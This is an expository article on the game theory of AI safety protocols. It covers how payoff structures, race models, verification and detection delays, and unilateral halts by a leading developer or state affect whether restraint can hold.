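# Stability of AI safety protocols under partial and universal adoption

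## What it means for a safety protocol to hold

An AI safety protocol is a rule that limits the development or release of AI systems. It may cap the speed of development, halt work beyond some level of capability, or require tests before release, and it may include a way to check that developers comply. Because developers compete, a rule that slows one of them can also make it lose customers, staff and influence. A protocol may therefore work only if every developer follows it. Analysts study this problem using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and draw much of their evidence from arms control and environmental treaties.

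The heads of two leading laboratories described the difficulty at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought a slightly slower pace might be good, so that society could get the change right, but added that this "would require some coordination". Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects human-level AI sooner than Hassabis does, but conceded that he preferred the later dates. When the moderator suggested he could just slow down, Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with them. He said that if the United States stopped selling those adversaries chips, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident that the two of them could work it out.

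At the end of the session, the moderator remarked that perhaps everyone should hope for the technology to take longer. One speaker replied, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* attributes the reply to Amodei, but the World Economic Forum's transcript and the one Gee (2026) published in *Letters #314/315* both attribute it to Hassabis. In a separate Davos interview, which Transformer also reported, Hassabis said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in.

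Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace by September 2026. An endorsement becomes a protocol only once it specifies what conduct would count as a breach.

### Actors, adoption and verification

An actor is a company or a state that decides whether to adopt a protocol. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), each company can slow its own pace but not that of other companies, and the same is true of countries. The payoff table below applies to both. The remedies differ, though, because a government can compel the companies on its territory, but no higher authority can compel governments. An agreement between states therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that members keep it because it is in their own interest.

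Adoption is unilateral when one actor follows the protocol, partial when some do, and universal when every actor able to do the restricted work follows it. Universal adoption may therefore need very few signatures. If only three states had the chips to train the largest models, a limit on training such models would be universal once those three had joined. An outsider is an actor that could do the restricted work but has not adopted the protocol, so a country without the chips would not be an outsider.

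Verification, which means collecting and judging evidence that members are keeping the rules, is only part of what makes cheating unattractive. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, cites a 1989 United States government assessment for START, the strategic nuclear arms treaty then being negotiated with the Soviet Union. The assessment separated three tasks: gathering information, working out whether a violation matters strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. The first two are verification, but without timely countermeasures, members may detect a violation and still be harmed by it.

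### The two-actor table

Take two actors, A and B. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between holding back and racing, which means developing at full speed. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is to an actor, all things counted. Gan labels the four payoffs C, T, R and S, and the table gives A's payoff first and B's second. (Many textbooks use R for the reward of mutual cooperation; here it stands for the race.)

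| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | C, C | S, T |
| **A races** | T, S | R, R |

Each actor gets a payoff of C if both hold back and R if both race. An actor gets T from an unanswered breakout, which is a secret advance while the other holds back, and S from waiting while its rival advances.

The order of the four payoffs depends on how dangerous the technology is and how much there is to win. In Gan's worked example, survival is worth 1 to each actor. Control over the technology is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one advances alone and takes all of it. Advancing lowers an actor's payoff by 0.8, and holding back lowers it by 0.2. A catastrophe destroys both kinds of value, and its probability is 10 percent if neither actor advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Mutual restraint gives each actor 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5.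 A lone breakout gives the actor that advances 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8, or 3.2. The numbers illustrate how the conditions work and are not forecasts. The middle column below gives all four payoffs, and the last column gives them after one change, explained further down.

| Payoff | Catastrophe risk of a lone advance: 20% | Catastrophe risk of a lone advance: 40% |
|---|---|---|
| C, mutual restraint | 2.5 | 2.5 |
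| T, unanswered breakout | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| R, mutual race | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| S, waiting while the rival advances | 0.6 | 0.4 |

To predict what the actors will do, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither actor can gain by changing only its own choice. In the middle column, if both actors hold back, either could raise its payoff from 2.5 to 3.2 by racing. If one races and the other holds back, the one holding back could raise its payoff from 0.6 to 1.0 by racing too. Neither case is an equilibrium. If both race, an actor that stopped alone would fall from 1.0 to 0.6, so neither will stop, and mutual racing is the only equilibrium.

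This is a prisoner's dilemma, which arises whenever the payoffs rank T, C, R, S from best to worst. Each actor does better by racing whatever the other does, but if both race, each gets 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it would get if both held back. Trust doesn't help, because an actor gains more from racing when it is sure its rival will hold back (0.7) than when it is sure its rival will race (0.4).

If the catastrophe risk of a lone advance rises from 20 to 40 percent and nothing else changes, T falls to 2.2, below C. With these inputs, T and C cross at a risk of 34 percent. The higher risk could be the right assumption if the danger came from the most advanced system in existence, however many actors were racing to build it. Neither actor now gains by racing when the other holds back, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium too, because an actor that stops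 alone falls from R to S.

When C is greater than T, the game is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Each actor holds back if it trusts the other enough to do the same, and the payoffs determine how much trust is enough. Compared with racing, holding back gains an actor 0.3 if the rival also holds back and loses it 0.6 if the rival races. Holding back is therefore worthwhile when the probability that the rival does too is at least 0.6 / (0.3 + 0.6), or two-thirds. Two actors who both prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome can still race if each thinks the other is less likely than that to hold back.

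The two men's remarks at Davos fit either game the laboratories might be facing. A wish for a joint slowdown puts C above R, and a refusal to slow down alone puts R above S. The games differ in whether T is above C, that is, whether a developer would still race if it were certain that everyone else had stopped. Nobody on stage addressed that; Hassabis's "I think so" comes closest, but an actor can sincerely support a joint pause and still be tempted to break it. Transformer called the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from the same remarks and treat the high-risk case as a coordination problem, in which a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that winning a race would bring lasting dominance, and lower T to equal C, the border between the two games.

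The game may also differ from one pair of actors to the next. Amodei expected to work things out with Hassabis but doubted that anyone could do so with a geopolitical rival. He may see a stag hunt in the first case and a prisoner's dilemma in the second, or he may see a stag hunt in both and trust only Hassabis enough to hold back. The difference matters greatly for protocol design. In a stag hunt, verification only has to reassure members that the others are complying, since no member wants to cheat on a partner that is keeping its word. In a prisoner's dilemma, the agreement has to change the payoffs, usually by making a breakout likely to be detected and met with a response.

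### Three tests

The table covers two actors and a single choice. A real protocol can fail because its members don't comply, because outsiders don't join, or because it doesn't achieve its purpose. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a climate treaty must attract broad participation, give its parties a reason to comply, and do both while requiring substantial cuts in emissions. He wrote that it is easy to design a treaty that does one or two of these things. The same three conditions can be used to test an AI safety protocol, with reductions in danger replacing cuts in emissions.

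A protocol passes the participation test if each member does better inside the agreement than outside it. This depends on what the others would do if a member left. With two actors, a departure normally restarts the race, so each member compares C, minus the burden of membership, with R. With ten, the other nine might keep holding back, and the one that left would get close to T without breaking any rule.

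An agreement passes the compliance test if each member does better keeping the rules than secretly breaking them. It can pass the first test and still fail this one. In a two-actor prisoner's dilemma without verification, both actors sign because C beats R, then both cheat because T beats C. The results can differ because the other members see a departure and can respond at once, but they can respond to cheating only after they detect it.

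A protocol passes the sufficiency test if it would reduce the danger enough, given what outsiders do, assuming that its members stay and obey regardless of their incentives. Game theory cannot determine how much reduction is enough. Some governments would be satisfied with a protocol that cut the chance of a catastrophe from 40 to 20 percent, while others would be appalled by it, so an analyst has to state the threshold before applying the test.

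Three invented cases show that the tests are independent, since each case passes one of them and fails the other two.

- **Participation only.** Five companies promise to keep their training runs below a certain size, and a government gives contracts only to companies that have promised. The contracts are worth more than the promise costs, so all five are better off as members. Nobody inspects anything, and a company that quietly exceeds the limit keeps its contracts and gains a lead. A sixth company, larger than the rest, never joined and trains at whatever size it likes, so the danger would barely fall even if the five were honest.
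- **Compliance only.** Three companies pause their most advanced work under resident inspectors, with ruinous fines for a breach. None of them would dream of cheating. But the agreement lets any member leave on a month's notice without penalty, and each would earn more by leaving, even if the other two then left as well. Meanwhile two outsiders at the same technical level continue at full speed.
- **Sufficiency only.** Two states own nearly all the world's advanced chips and agree to stop training the most dangerous systems. No outsider can do such work, so the danger would fall far enough if both kept their word. The treaty provides for no inspections, and a secret programme would win a decisive lead. It also binds the remaining party for a year after the other withdraws, which makes open withdrawal as profitable as cheating.

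Real agreements pass two of the tests more often than just one. When Barrett wrote, nearly every country belonged to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change and compliance was perfect, but the convention did not require anyone to reduce emissions. Negotiators can also accept a worse result on one test to get a better result on another. After the United States announced that it would not ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that did set limits, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for their carbon sinks, such as forests, as a condition of ratifying. Granting this credit gained the treaty members but reduced its effect somewhat.

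### The order of the analysis

The natural starting point is the payoff table without an agreement. If developers would hold back anyway, out of fear of the technology or trust in one another, a protocol has little to enforce. Models of AI races can help show when that is likely. If developers would not hold back, the next case is a single adopter, because unilateral restraint needs nobody else's consent. Everyone else is then an outsider, so whether the protocol holds depends mainly on the sufficiency test.

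If one adopter is not enough, the analyst applies the participation test to increasingly large groups to find how many members an agreement can keep. The analyst then repeats the sufficiency test to account for the actors still outside. Members may be able to slow these actors, for instance by refusing to sell them chips, as Amodei proposed. If a single outsider could undo the benefit whatever the members did, only universal adoption will pass the sufficiency test.

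The analyst assesses compliance last, because the temptation to cheat depends on who has joined and what a member could gain from a breakout. The analyst works out how much checking would deter a breach and for how long, and then which verification methods rivals would allow in their data centres. The analyst then adds the burden of inspections to the participation test, since a member that loses more from inspections than it gains from mutual restraint will do better outside the protocol.

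## Whether developers would hold back without an agreement

The four payoffs in the two-actor table are assumptions. To find out which game developers are in, an analyst has to derive the payoffs from how much danger an advance adds, how much profit it brings, and how soon rivals notice what a developer is doing. Researchers have built a series of models to do this. The actors in this section are companies, except in the last part, where they are states. No agreement binds the companies in these models, so they hold back only if doing so benefits them. As before, the numbers are illustrations, not forecasts.

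### A race settled in one move

The starting point is *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman that models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses once how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. The winner's care is also the probability that its AI works safely. If it doesn't, there is a disaster and every team gets 0. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does, where e is the enmity between teams. Teams don't mind who wins when e is 0, and they consider a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

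Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that takes slightly less care is slightly more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. These effects balance when each of n teams sets its level of care at μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1, where μ is the spread of capabilities and e is the level of enmity. More teams and more enmity both reduce care. A wider spread of capabilities increases it, because cutting corners then has less influence on who wins. With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team's level of care is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If enmity falls by half, both teams take full care and the risk disappears.

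If every team knows every capability and enmity stays at 1, the weaker of two teams loses nothing by dropping its care to zero, so it does. The leader can then take care only up to the size of its lead. Two capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, so the leader's care averages a third and the risk rises to 67 percent.

| Teams (full enmity, μ = 1) | Risk if no capabilities are known | Risk if all are known |
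|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

The danger is higher in every row when teams know their rivals' strength. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind is more reluctant to cut corners, because doing so would often gain it nothing. Knowing that a rival is close removes this restraint. The knowledge makes less difference as the number of teams grows, because some rival is then nearly always close behind.

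The result depends on each team moving only once. A team can't slow down in response to a rival's restraint or speed up in response to a breach, so it can use information about the rival only to decide how much to skimp on safety.

### Racing and pacing when firms can respond

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives firms that ability. Two firms can change their speed of development at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and each sees the other's progress immediately. A firm's capability is the total of its past development, and the capability frontier is the level of the more capable firm. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, advances at a constant speed g, slower than the firms' maximum. There is no risk of disaster while the frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier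 is above it, the firms face a hazard, a chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing at that point doesn't remove the hazard until the threshold catches up, because the systems already built remain dangerous.

The firms race to increase their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a smaller rate β. If both advance at full speed, each firm's profit grows at a rate α − β.

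Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while a firm that is ahead may keep developing for a while but then waits for its rival or the threshold to reach it. When the two firms are level below the threshold, they race up to it and then advance with it at speed g. If they are level above the threshold, they pause, unless safety is so far behind that waiting for it would not be worthwhile.

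The equilibrium depends on what slowing down costs. A leader that slows from full speed to g while its rival keeps racing gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. If both firms slow, each gives up only (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's slower progress makes up for part of the loss. When the hazard is constant above the threshold, these two costs are the paper's two cutoffs:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
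- If it lies between the two cutoffs, both are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

When the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh apply the same cutoffs to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the growing hazard.

In one example, time is measured in years, α is 0.3, and β is 0.2. Safety advances at half the firms' maximum speed (g = 0.5), and firms discount future profits at 15 percent a year. Under joint pacing, profits grow at 5 percent a year without danger, so they are worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10 times current annual profit. Under joint racing, profits grow at 10 percent a year but may end at any time. With a constant hazard h, they are worth 1/(0.05 + h) times current annual profit. The two values are equal when h is 0.05.

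That comparison alone doesn't settle what firms will do, since no firm chooses for both. But the lower cutoff is also 0.05, because a firm on the threshold can guarantee itself at least the racing value by racing forever, whatever its rival does, and so won't agree to pace for less. The comparison leaves out the upper cutoff. Racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard reaches 0.15, three times the level at which both firms would be better off pacing.

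| Hazard per year | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | Equilibrium strategies | Longest concealment that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 12.5 | 10 | Racing | None |
| 0.06 | 9.1 | 10 | Racing and pacing | 1.0 year |
| 0.10 | 6.7 | 10 | Racing and pacing | 5.8 years |
| 0.20 | 4.0 | 10 | Pacing | Any |

In the top row, the firms prefer a joint race to joint restraint, even though the race will eventually end in disaster, so their situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. The rest of society may have very different preferences, but the firms' payoffs don't include its losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if they did. An agreement would not benefit such firms, and a government that wanted restraint would have to change their payoffs from racing.

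The middle rows are a stag hunt. At a hazard of 0.10, each firm would do 50% better if both slowed down, but a firm that slows down while its rival is committed to racing loses its position and reduces the danger only briefly, if at all. In the bottom row, the danger is high enough that a leader benefits from slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

Even when pacing is an equilibrium, firms also have to start it early enough. At a hazard of 0.10, two equally advanced firms will race forever if they are more than 1.6 years of full-speed development above the threshold. They would have to pause for over 3.2 years while safety caught up, and during that time they would still face the hazard and have no growth.

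Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If safety advanced at 0.8 of the maximum speed instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.02 and 0.06, and a hazard of 0.10 would rule out the racing strategy. Patience also helps when the hazard grows with distance, because patient firms give more weight to the greater dangers further along.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

These results assume that each firm sees its rival's true capability. In practice, laboratories use their newest systems internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it, and assume that rivals see only deployed models. A firm that has promised itself to pace can now accelerate in secret during the lag. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing, the firm has a lead that the rival cannot close.

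The last column of the table applies their condition to the example. At a hazard of 0.06, pacing survives only if firms can't conceal their progress for more than a year. At 0.10, it survives almost six years of concealment, because a secret lead is worth less when the race that follows is likely to end in disaster. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. But with a lag, joint racing is also a possible outcome at every hazard, including those at which the racing strategy fails when firms can see each other's progress without a lag.

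Concealment can thus turn a problem of trust into a prisoner's dilemma. Within the limit, a firm prefers joint pacing to a secret breakout, but it has to trust the other firm to pace too. Beyond the limit, it prefers a secret breakout to joint pacing, though it still prefers joint pacing to joint racing. Two companies could cross the limit just by keeping their best models to themselves for longer, even if the danger and the profits stayed the same. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to an evaluator embedded in the company. The later analysis of compliance covers the drawbacks of such monitoring.

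### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, published two months earlier, Fudenberg and Koh studied firms that can stop but never restart. In their model, the danger comes from advancing the frontier, so it ends when the last firm stops.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the frontier advances at least as far as a monopolist would take it. Its ceiling is the point at which a firm tied with its rival would stop even if it believed the rival had already stopped. Below that ceiling, a firm may keep going because it hopes to pull ahead of a rival that is about to stop, and its rival may be hoping for the same. At the ceiling, either firm can safely stop, because the other will see it and have no reason to go on alone. In one of the paper's examples, firms compete for market share while the hazard rises steadily. With the plotted values, a monopolist would stop after about 1.9 units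 of development and the ceiling is about 3.5. In the computed equilibrium, both firms reach the ceiling.

Slow detection weakens the case for stopping. Until its rival notices, a firm that stops falls behind and remains exposed to the hazard. If detection is slow enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, though there are still equilibria in which both firms stop. With faster detection, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would prefer the other to stop first, so both overshoot the ceiling. As the detection delay shortens, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion.

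Firms can tolerate a much longer delay when the danger is greater. In the paper's main numerical case, a continuing race would bring disaster after one unit of time on average, and racing forever becomes an equilibrium only when the average delay exceeds 15 units. With a danger that severe, a firm gains from stopping even if its rival will probably not notice in time.

The authors then add distrust. Each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever the evidence. This produces three zones:

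- With low trust, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, even if both firms are in fact reasonable.
- With medium trust, two reasonable firms may stop together at once, but they may also race forever. Neither is willing to stop first.
- With high trust, a firm will stop first if it thinks its rival is likely to hold out. Two reasonable firms may still race forever, but the probability has an upper limit that falls with the square of the odds that a rival is reasonable.

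Faster detection can make firms less likely to stop, up to a point. Suppose two firms plan to stop on the same day. Each is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other really stopped. If news is slow, a long wait for confirmation prolongs the danger, so each firm does better to stop on schedule. Faster news shortens the wait and makes it less dangerous, and once both firms prefer to wait, neither stops. A firm does better to stop first only when news is faster still, because a reasonable rival will then follow quickly.

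In the paper's numerical example, a firm believes there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is reasonable. If detection takes 3 units of time on average, the firms can still stop together. If it takes 1 unit, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. At 0.5 units, firms become willing to stop first, but the probability that two reasonable firms race forever could still be as high as about 90 percent. Even instant detection would lower that upper limit only to about 30 percent. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm if firms were relying on a fixed common date for stopping. A very large improvement would help, but distrust could still do harm.

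The disagreement with the 2016 model over transparency comes mostly from what the firms learn and when. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams learn how strong their rivals are before making a choice they can't revise. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival has slowed down or stopped, and can respond by doing the same. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms in a static race, like the one in the earlier paper, have no chance to observe and respond to each other's conduct. A disclosure rule may well have both effects, because a report that shows a laboratory is keeping its pace also shows how far ahead it is. The more freely companies can still adjust their speed, the more the later models apply.

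Their two papers also differ on whether greater danger promotes restraint. It does in the pacing model, where safety eventually catches up, and in the basic stopping model, where danger ends with the race. In an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, where the hazard persists after everyone has stopped, the rate at which the hazard grows restrains firms. A uniformly higher level of danger prolongs the race, because firms that already expect to lose everything have little left to protect. Public warnings about the danger of existing systems would therefore have opposite effects depending on whether companies believed that safety research could ever remove that danger.

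### Near and distant prizes

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model calculate perfectly. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes only that players try strategies and copy the ones with higher payoffs. In its simulated population of 100, players meet in pairs and race through a series of development steps towards a large prize, collecting small benefits on the way. Safe players give up some payoff at every step. Unsafe players don't, and they move faster, at 1.5 times the safe speed in the main case, but they may suffer a setback that destroys all their gains. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their opponent's last move.

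When the prize is near, it outweighs everything else. Suppose unsafe players move s times as fast as safe ones, and let p be the probability that an unsafe player who never takes precautions has a setback. Two unsafe players reach the prize sooner and so earn s times as much per step as two safe ones, but they keep it only with probability 1 − p. The pair therefore does better by being safe if p exceeds 1 − 1/s. The threshold is higher for an individual who is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival, because an unsafe player takes the whole prize from a safe one. That individual does better by being safe only if p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s).

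At a speed of 1.5, these conditions put the boundaries at setback risks of 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, the players race and are better off doing so. Above 78 percent, they learn to be safe. In between, they drift into unsafe development, even though all would earn more if all were safe. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and recommend regulation only there.

The dilemma zone contains both games from the two-actor table. An unsafe player facing a safe one earns more than it would under mutual safety as long as the risk is below 1 − 1/(2s), or 67 percent. The players are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma from 33 to 67 percent and a stag hunt from 67 to 78 percent. They still race in the stag hunt, because the unsafe choice has the higher expected payoff for a player who can't tell what its rival will do. Reassurance about the rival's choice might be enough to prevent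 this, but in the prisoner's dilemma it would only make the unsafe choice more tempting.

When the prize is very distant, the benefits collected along the way matter more, and safe strategies spread even at risks where a near prize would produce a race. In the simulations, this change happens at around 10,000 steps. At low risk, the problem can then reverse, with players holding back even though they would all earn more by taking risks. Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk-taking in that case, because they measure welfare by the players' average earnings. They found the same zones when the racers shared the damage, but their model doesn't count harm to people outside the race. The number of steps matters only through what the players expect to gain, so a company's belief that the prize is close could start a race even if the technology hasn't changed.

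In that model, every player is equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the players on networks instead. The results hardly changed on a regular grid, where everyone has the same number of rivals, but unsafe development became much rarer on networks where a few players compete with very many others and most compete with few. Well-connected players have many imitators, so their conduct spreads. If the AI industry is connected in this way, restraint by a few central companies could reduce unsafe development more than their number suggests, though the finding depends on smaller companies copying what succeeds for the larger ones.

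### What people did in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a similar race on people. They recruited 471 participants online, and 340 completed the task. Each participant played a technology company and faced one competitor. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more in that round whatever the competitor chose. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player furthest ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

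Unsafe choices carried a private risk. Depending on the group, a winner who had always chosen unsafe had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing all earnings from the race. A winner who had chosen unsafe half the time faced half that risk, and losers faced none. From the second round on, participants chose unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent groups.

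The researchers preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but they did not. Participants' taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, did not predict unsafe play either. The higher figure for the 10 percent group is harder to interpret because the researchers added that group after seeing the first results. About 69 percent of its analysed participants were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other groups, and the difference in play was no longer statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

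A player's expected earnings suggest why the size of the risk had so little effect. The table gives these earnings in three situations over nine rounds, the expected length of the race.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | One unsafe step against a safe rival | Both always unsafe | Observed unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 7 | 56% |

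A single unsafe step was enough to beat a rival who stayed safe, and it exposed the winner to only a ninth of the maximum risk. The temptation to take that step was therefore almost the same in all three groups, even though a full race was mildly profitable in one and ruinous in another. At 60 and 90 percent, the players were in a prisoner's dilemma, and raising the penalty for a full race did not change that. A protocol that punishes companies in proportion to how often they violate it may have the same weakness if one small violation is enough to win the market.

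The other findings come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han devised after seeing the data. In a regression without interactions, the odds that a participant chose unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. In the type of regression they had preregistered, the association was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Participants who were behind tended to choose unsafe more often, but in the full regressions this held only when both players had been safe in the previous round, and it was significant in only one of the two versions. Among participants who had just chosen unsafe, those who were behind tended to choose unsafe less often.

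The experiment gives some support to the idea that one competitor's racing leads others to race, which makes early moves important. It can't show how company leaders would act with their own firms at stake. It also left out the shared catastrophe that is central to the Fudenberg and Koh models. A participant's recklessness could ruin only that participant, so a rival's only reason to fear it was the chance of losing the prize.

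### What winning would pay a state

Governments don't maximise profit, and the dispute over whether they should race is about how much winning would be worth. Many American advocates of a race expect advanced AI to give the first state to control it a decisive strategic advantage (enough superiority to dominate all others). In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire such AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the advocates' reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma. A state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for waiting while its rival races. They say the order of these numbers matters but their size matters little.

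Their first objection lowers the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1. A race would leave less time to study each generation of systems before the next arrived. It would also make safety tests less useful, since finding a danger helps only a developer that can stop. And alignment, making an AI system act as its developers intend, would not remove the other dangers they list, such as misuse by whoever controls the system or a war to stop a rival from getting it.

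This objection makes a race look worse but doesn't change what a state should do, because the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival races, a state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. If its rival holds back, it gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back.

The second objection, their doubt that dominance would last, does change the game, because it lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3. They think that a small lead might not be enough and that a large one would be hard to keep. A rival could steal the leading model, since no laboratory can yet keep out a determined state, or sabotage the data centres training its successor. An extremely rapid advance might produce a large lead, but it would also increase the chance that nobody controlled the result. The advocates would reply that AI may speed up its own development so much that a few months' lead becomes impossible to overcome,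 and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that their considerations aren't conclusive.

Even if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right, equal payoffs of 3 are a weak basis for restraint. A state that is sure its rival will hold back is indifferent between racing and holding back. If it has any doubt, racing is better, because the state gains 1 by racing if its rival races and loses nothing if its rival holds back. They are correct that racing no longer beats restraint in every case, but it never does worse. A cautious government has a reason to hold back only if racing alone is clearly worse than mutual restraint.

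Their own first objection could provide that reason. They lower the payoff from a mutual race to reflect the danger of haste, but not the payoff from racing alone, although a state that rushes ahead by itself may also lose control of what it builds. In Gan's example, the risk of a lone advance turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Benefits from cooperation, such as joint safety research, would also encourage restraint by making mutual restraint more valuable.

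The hardest case for advocates of holding back is a rival that will race whatever happens. Most of the danger would then exist anyway, and a state that held back would also risk domination by the rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case, which they think is unrealistic. In 2025 they cited modest government investment and the movement of researchers between countries as signs that no such race had begun. They also note that extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. A government that gave this enough weight might hold back even if the rival was certain to race, provided that its own restraint made extinction less likely.

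Their argument against racing therefore relies heavily on one state's influence over its rival. They hold that a state that refrains makes its rival substantially less likely to race, because racing alarms the rival and persuades it that mutual restraint is hopeless. If that influence is strong, a single actor might slow the others by stopping first.

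## What happens when one developer or country adopts alone

A developer that adopts a safety protocol alone can reduce the danger by making its own systems safer before its rivals catch up, or by changing what those rivals do. An analyst can estimate how much time the developer has from the size of its lead and how its rivals make progress. Its influence over rivals is harder to measure, and most of the evidence comes from one company, Anthropic. This section starts with calculations about two countries, using numbers that are illustrations, not forecasts, and then discusses companies.

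### How long a leader can stop

Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. A follower's own research raises its capability by an amount a each month. Diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, also closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month, so the follower gains more from diffusion when it is further behind.

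Suppose the leader halts when the gap is G₀. The gap then shrinks by a + δG a month, so after t months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ.

The follower catches up when this reaches zero. Solving for t gives the catch-up time,

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a.

The quantity u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. If the follower was keeping pace until then, the raw lead, or how many months the follower trails by, is G₀/(a + δG₀). The ratio of T* to the raw lead is (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u. It is 1 without diffusion and grows with u, because a follower that was mostly learning from the leader slows most when the leader stops.

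For a six-month lead to allow a twelve-month halt, the ratio has to be 2, which requires a u of about 3.9. Diffusion then closes about 13 percent of the gap a month. If the initial gap counts as 100 units, the follower progresses like this:

| Months since the halt | Remaining gap | Monthly gain from diffusion | Monthly gain from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
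| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

If the follower had kept its initial speed of 16.7 units a month, it would have caught up in six months. Instead, it still has 31 units to go at that point, and its speed has fallen by more than half.

Gan took the six-month lead and the twelve-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, so the twelve months are an assumption rather than a finding. If both figures are right, the formula implies that diffusion must supply about 80 percent of the follower's progress when the leader halts. With a four-month lead it would have to supply 94 percent, and with an eight-month lead 58 percent. Gan infers this share and does not measure it, and a government that overestimates how much its rival depends on diffusion will halt for too long.

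In Gan's full model, in which compute keeps growing, a follower six months behind needs 12.0 months to catch up if diffusion supplies 81 percent of its initial progress, 7.6 months if it supplies 41 percent, and 6.0 months if it supplies none. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months even without diffusion, because it repeats the leader's last six months of work with more compute than the leader had at the time.

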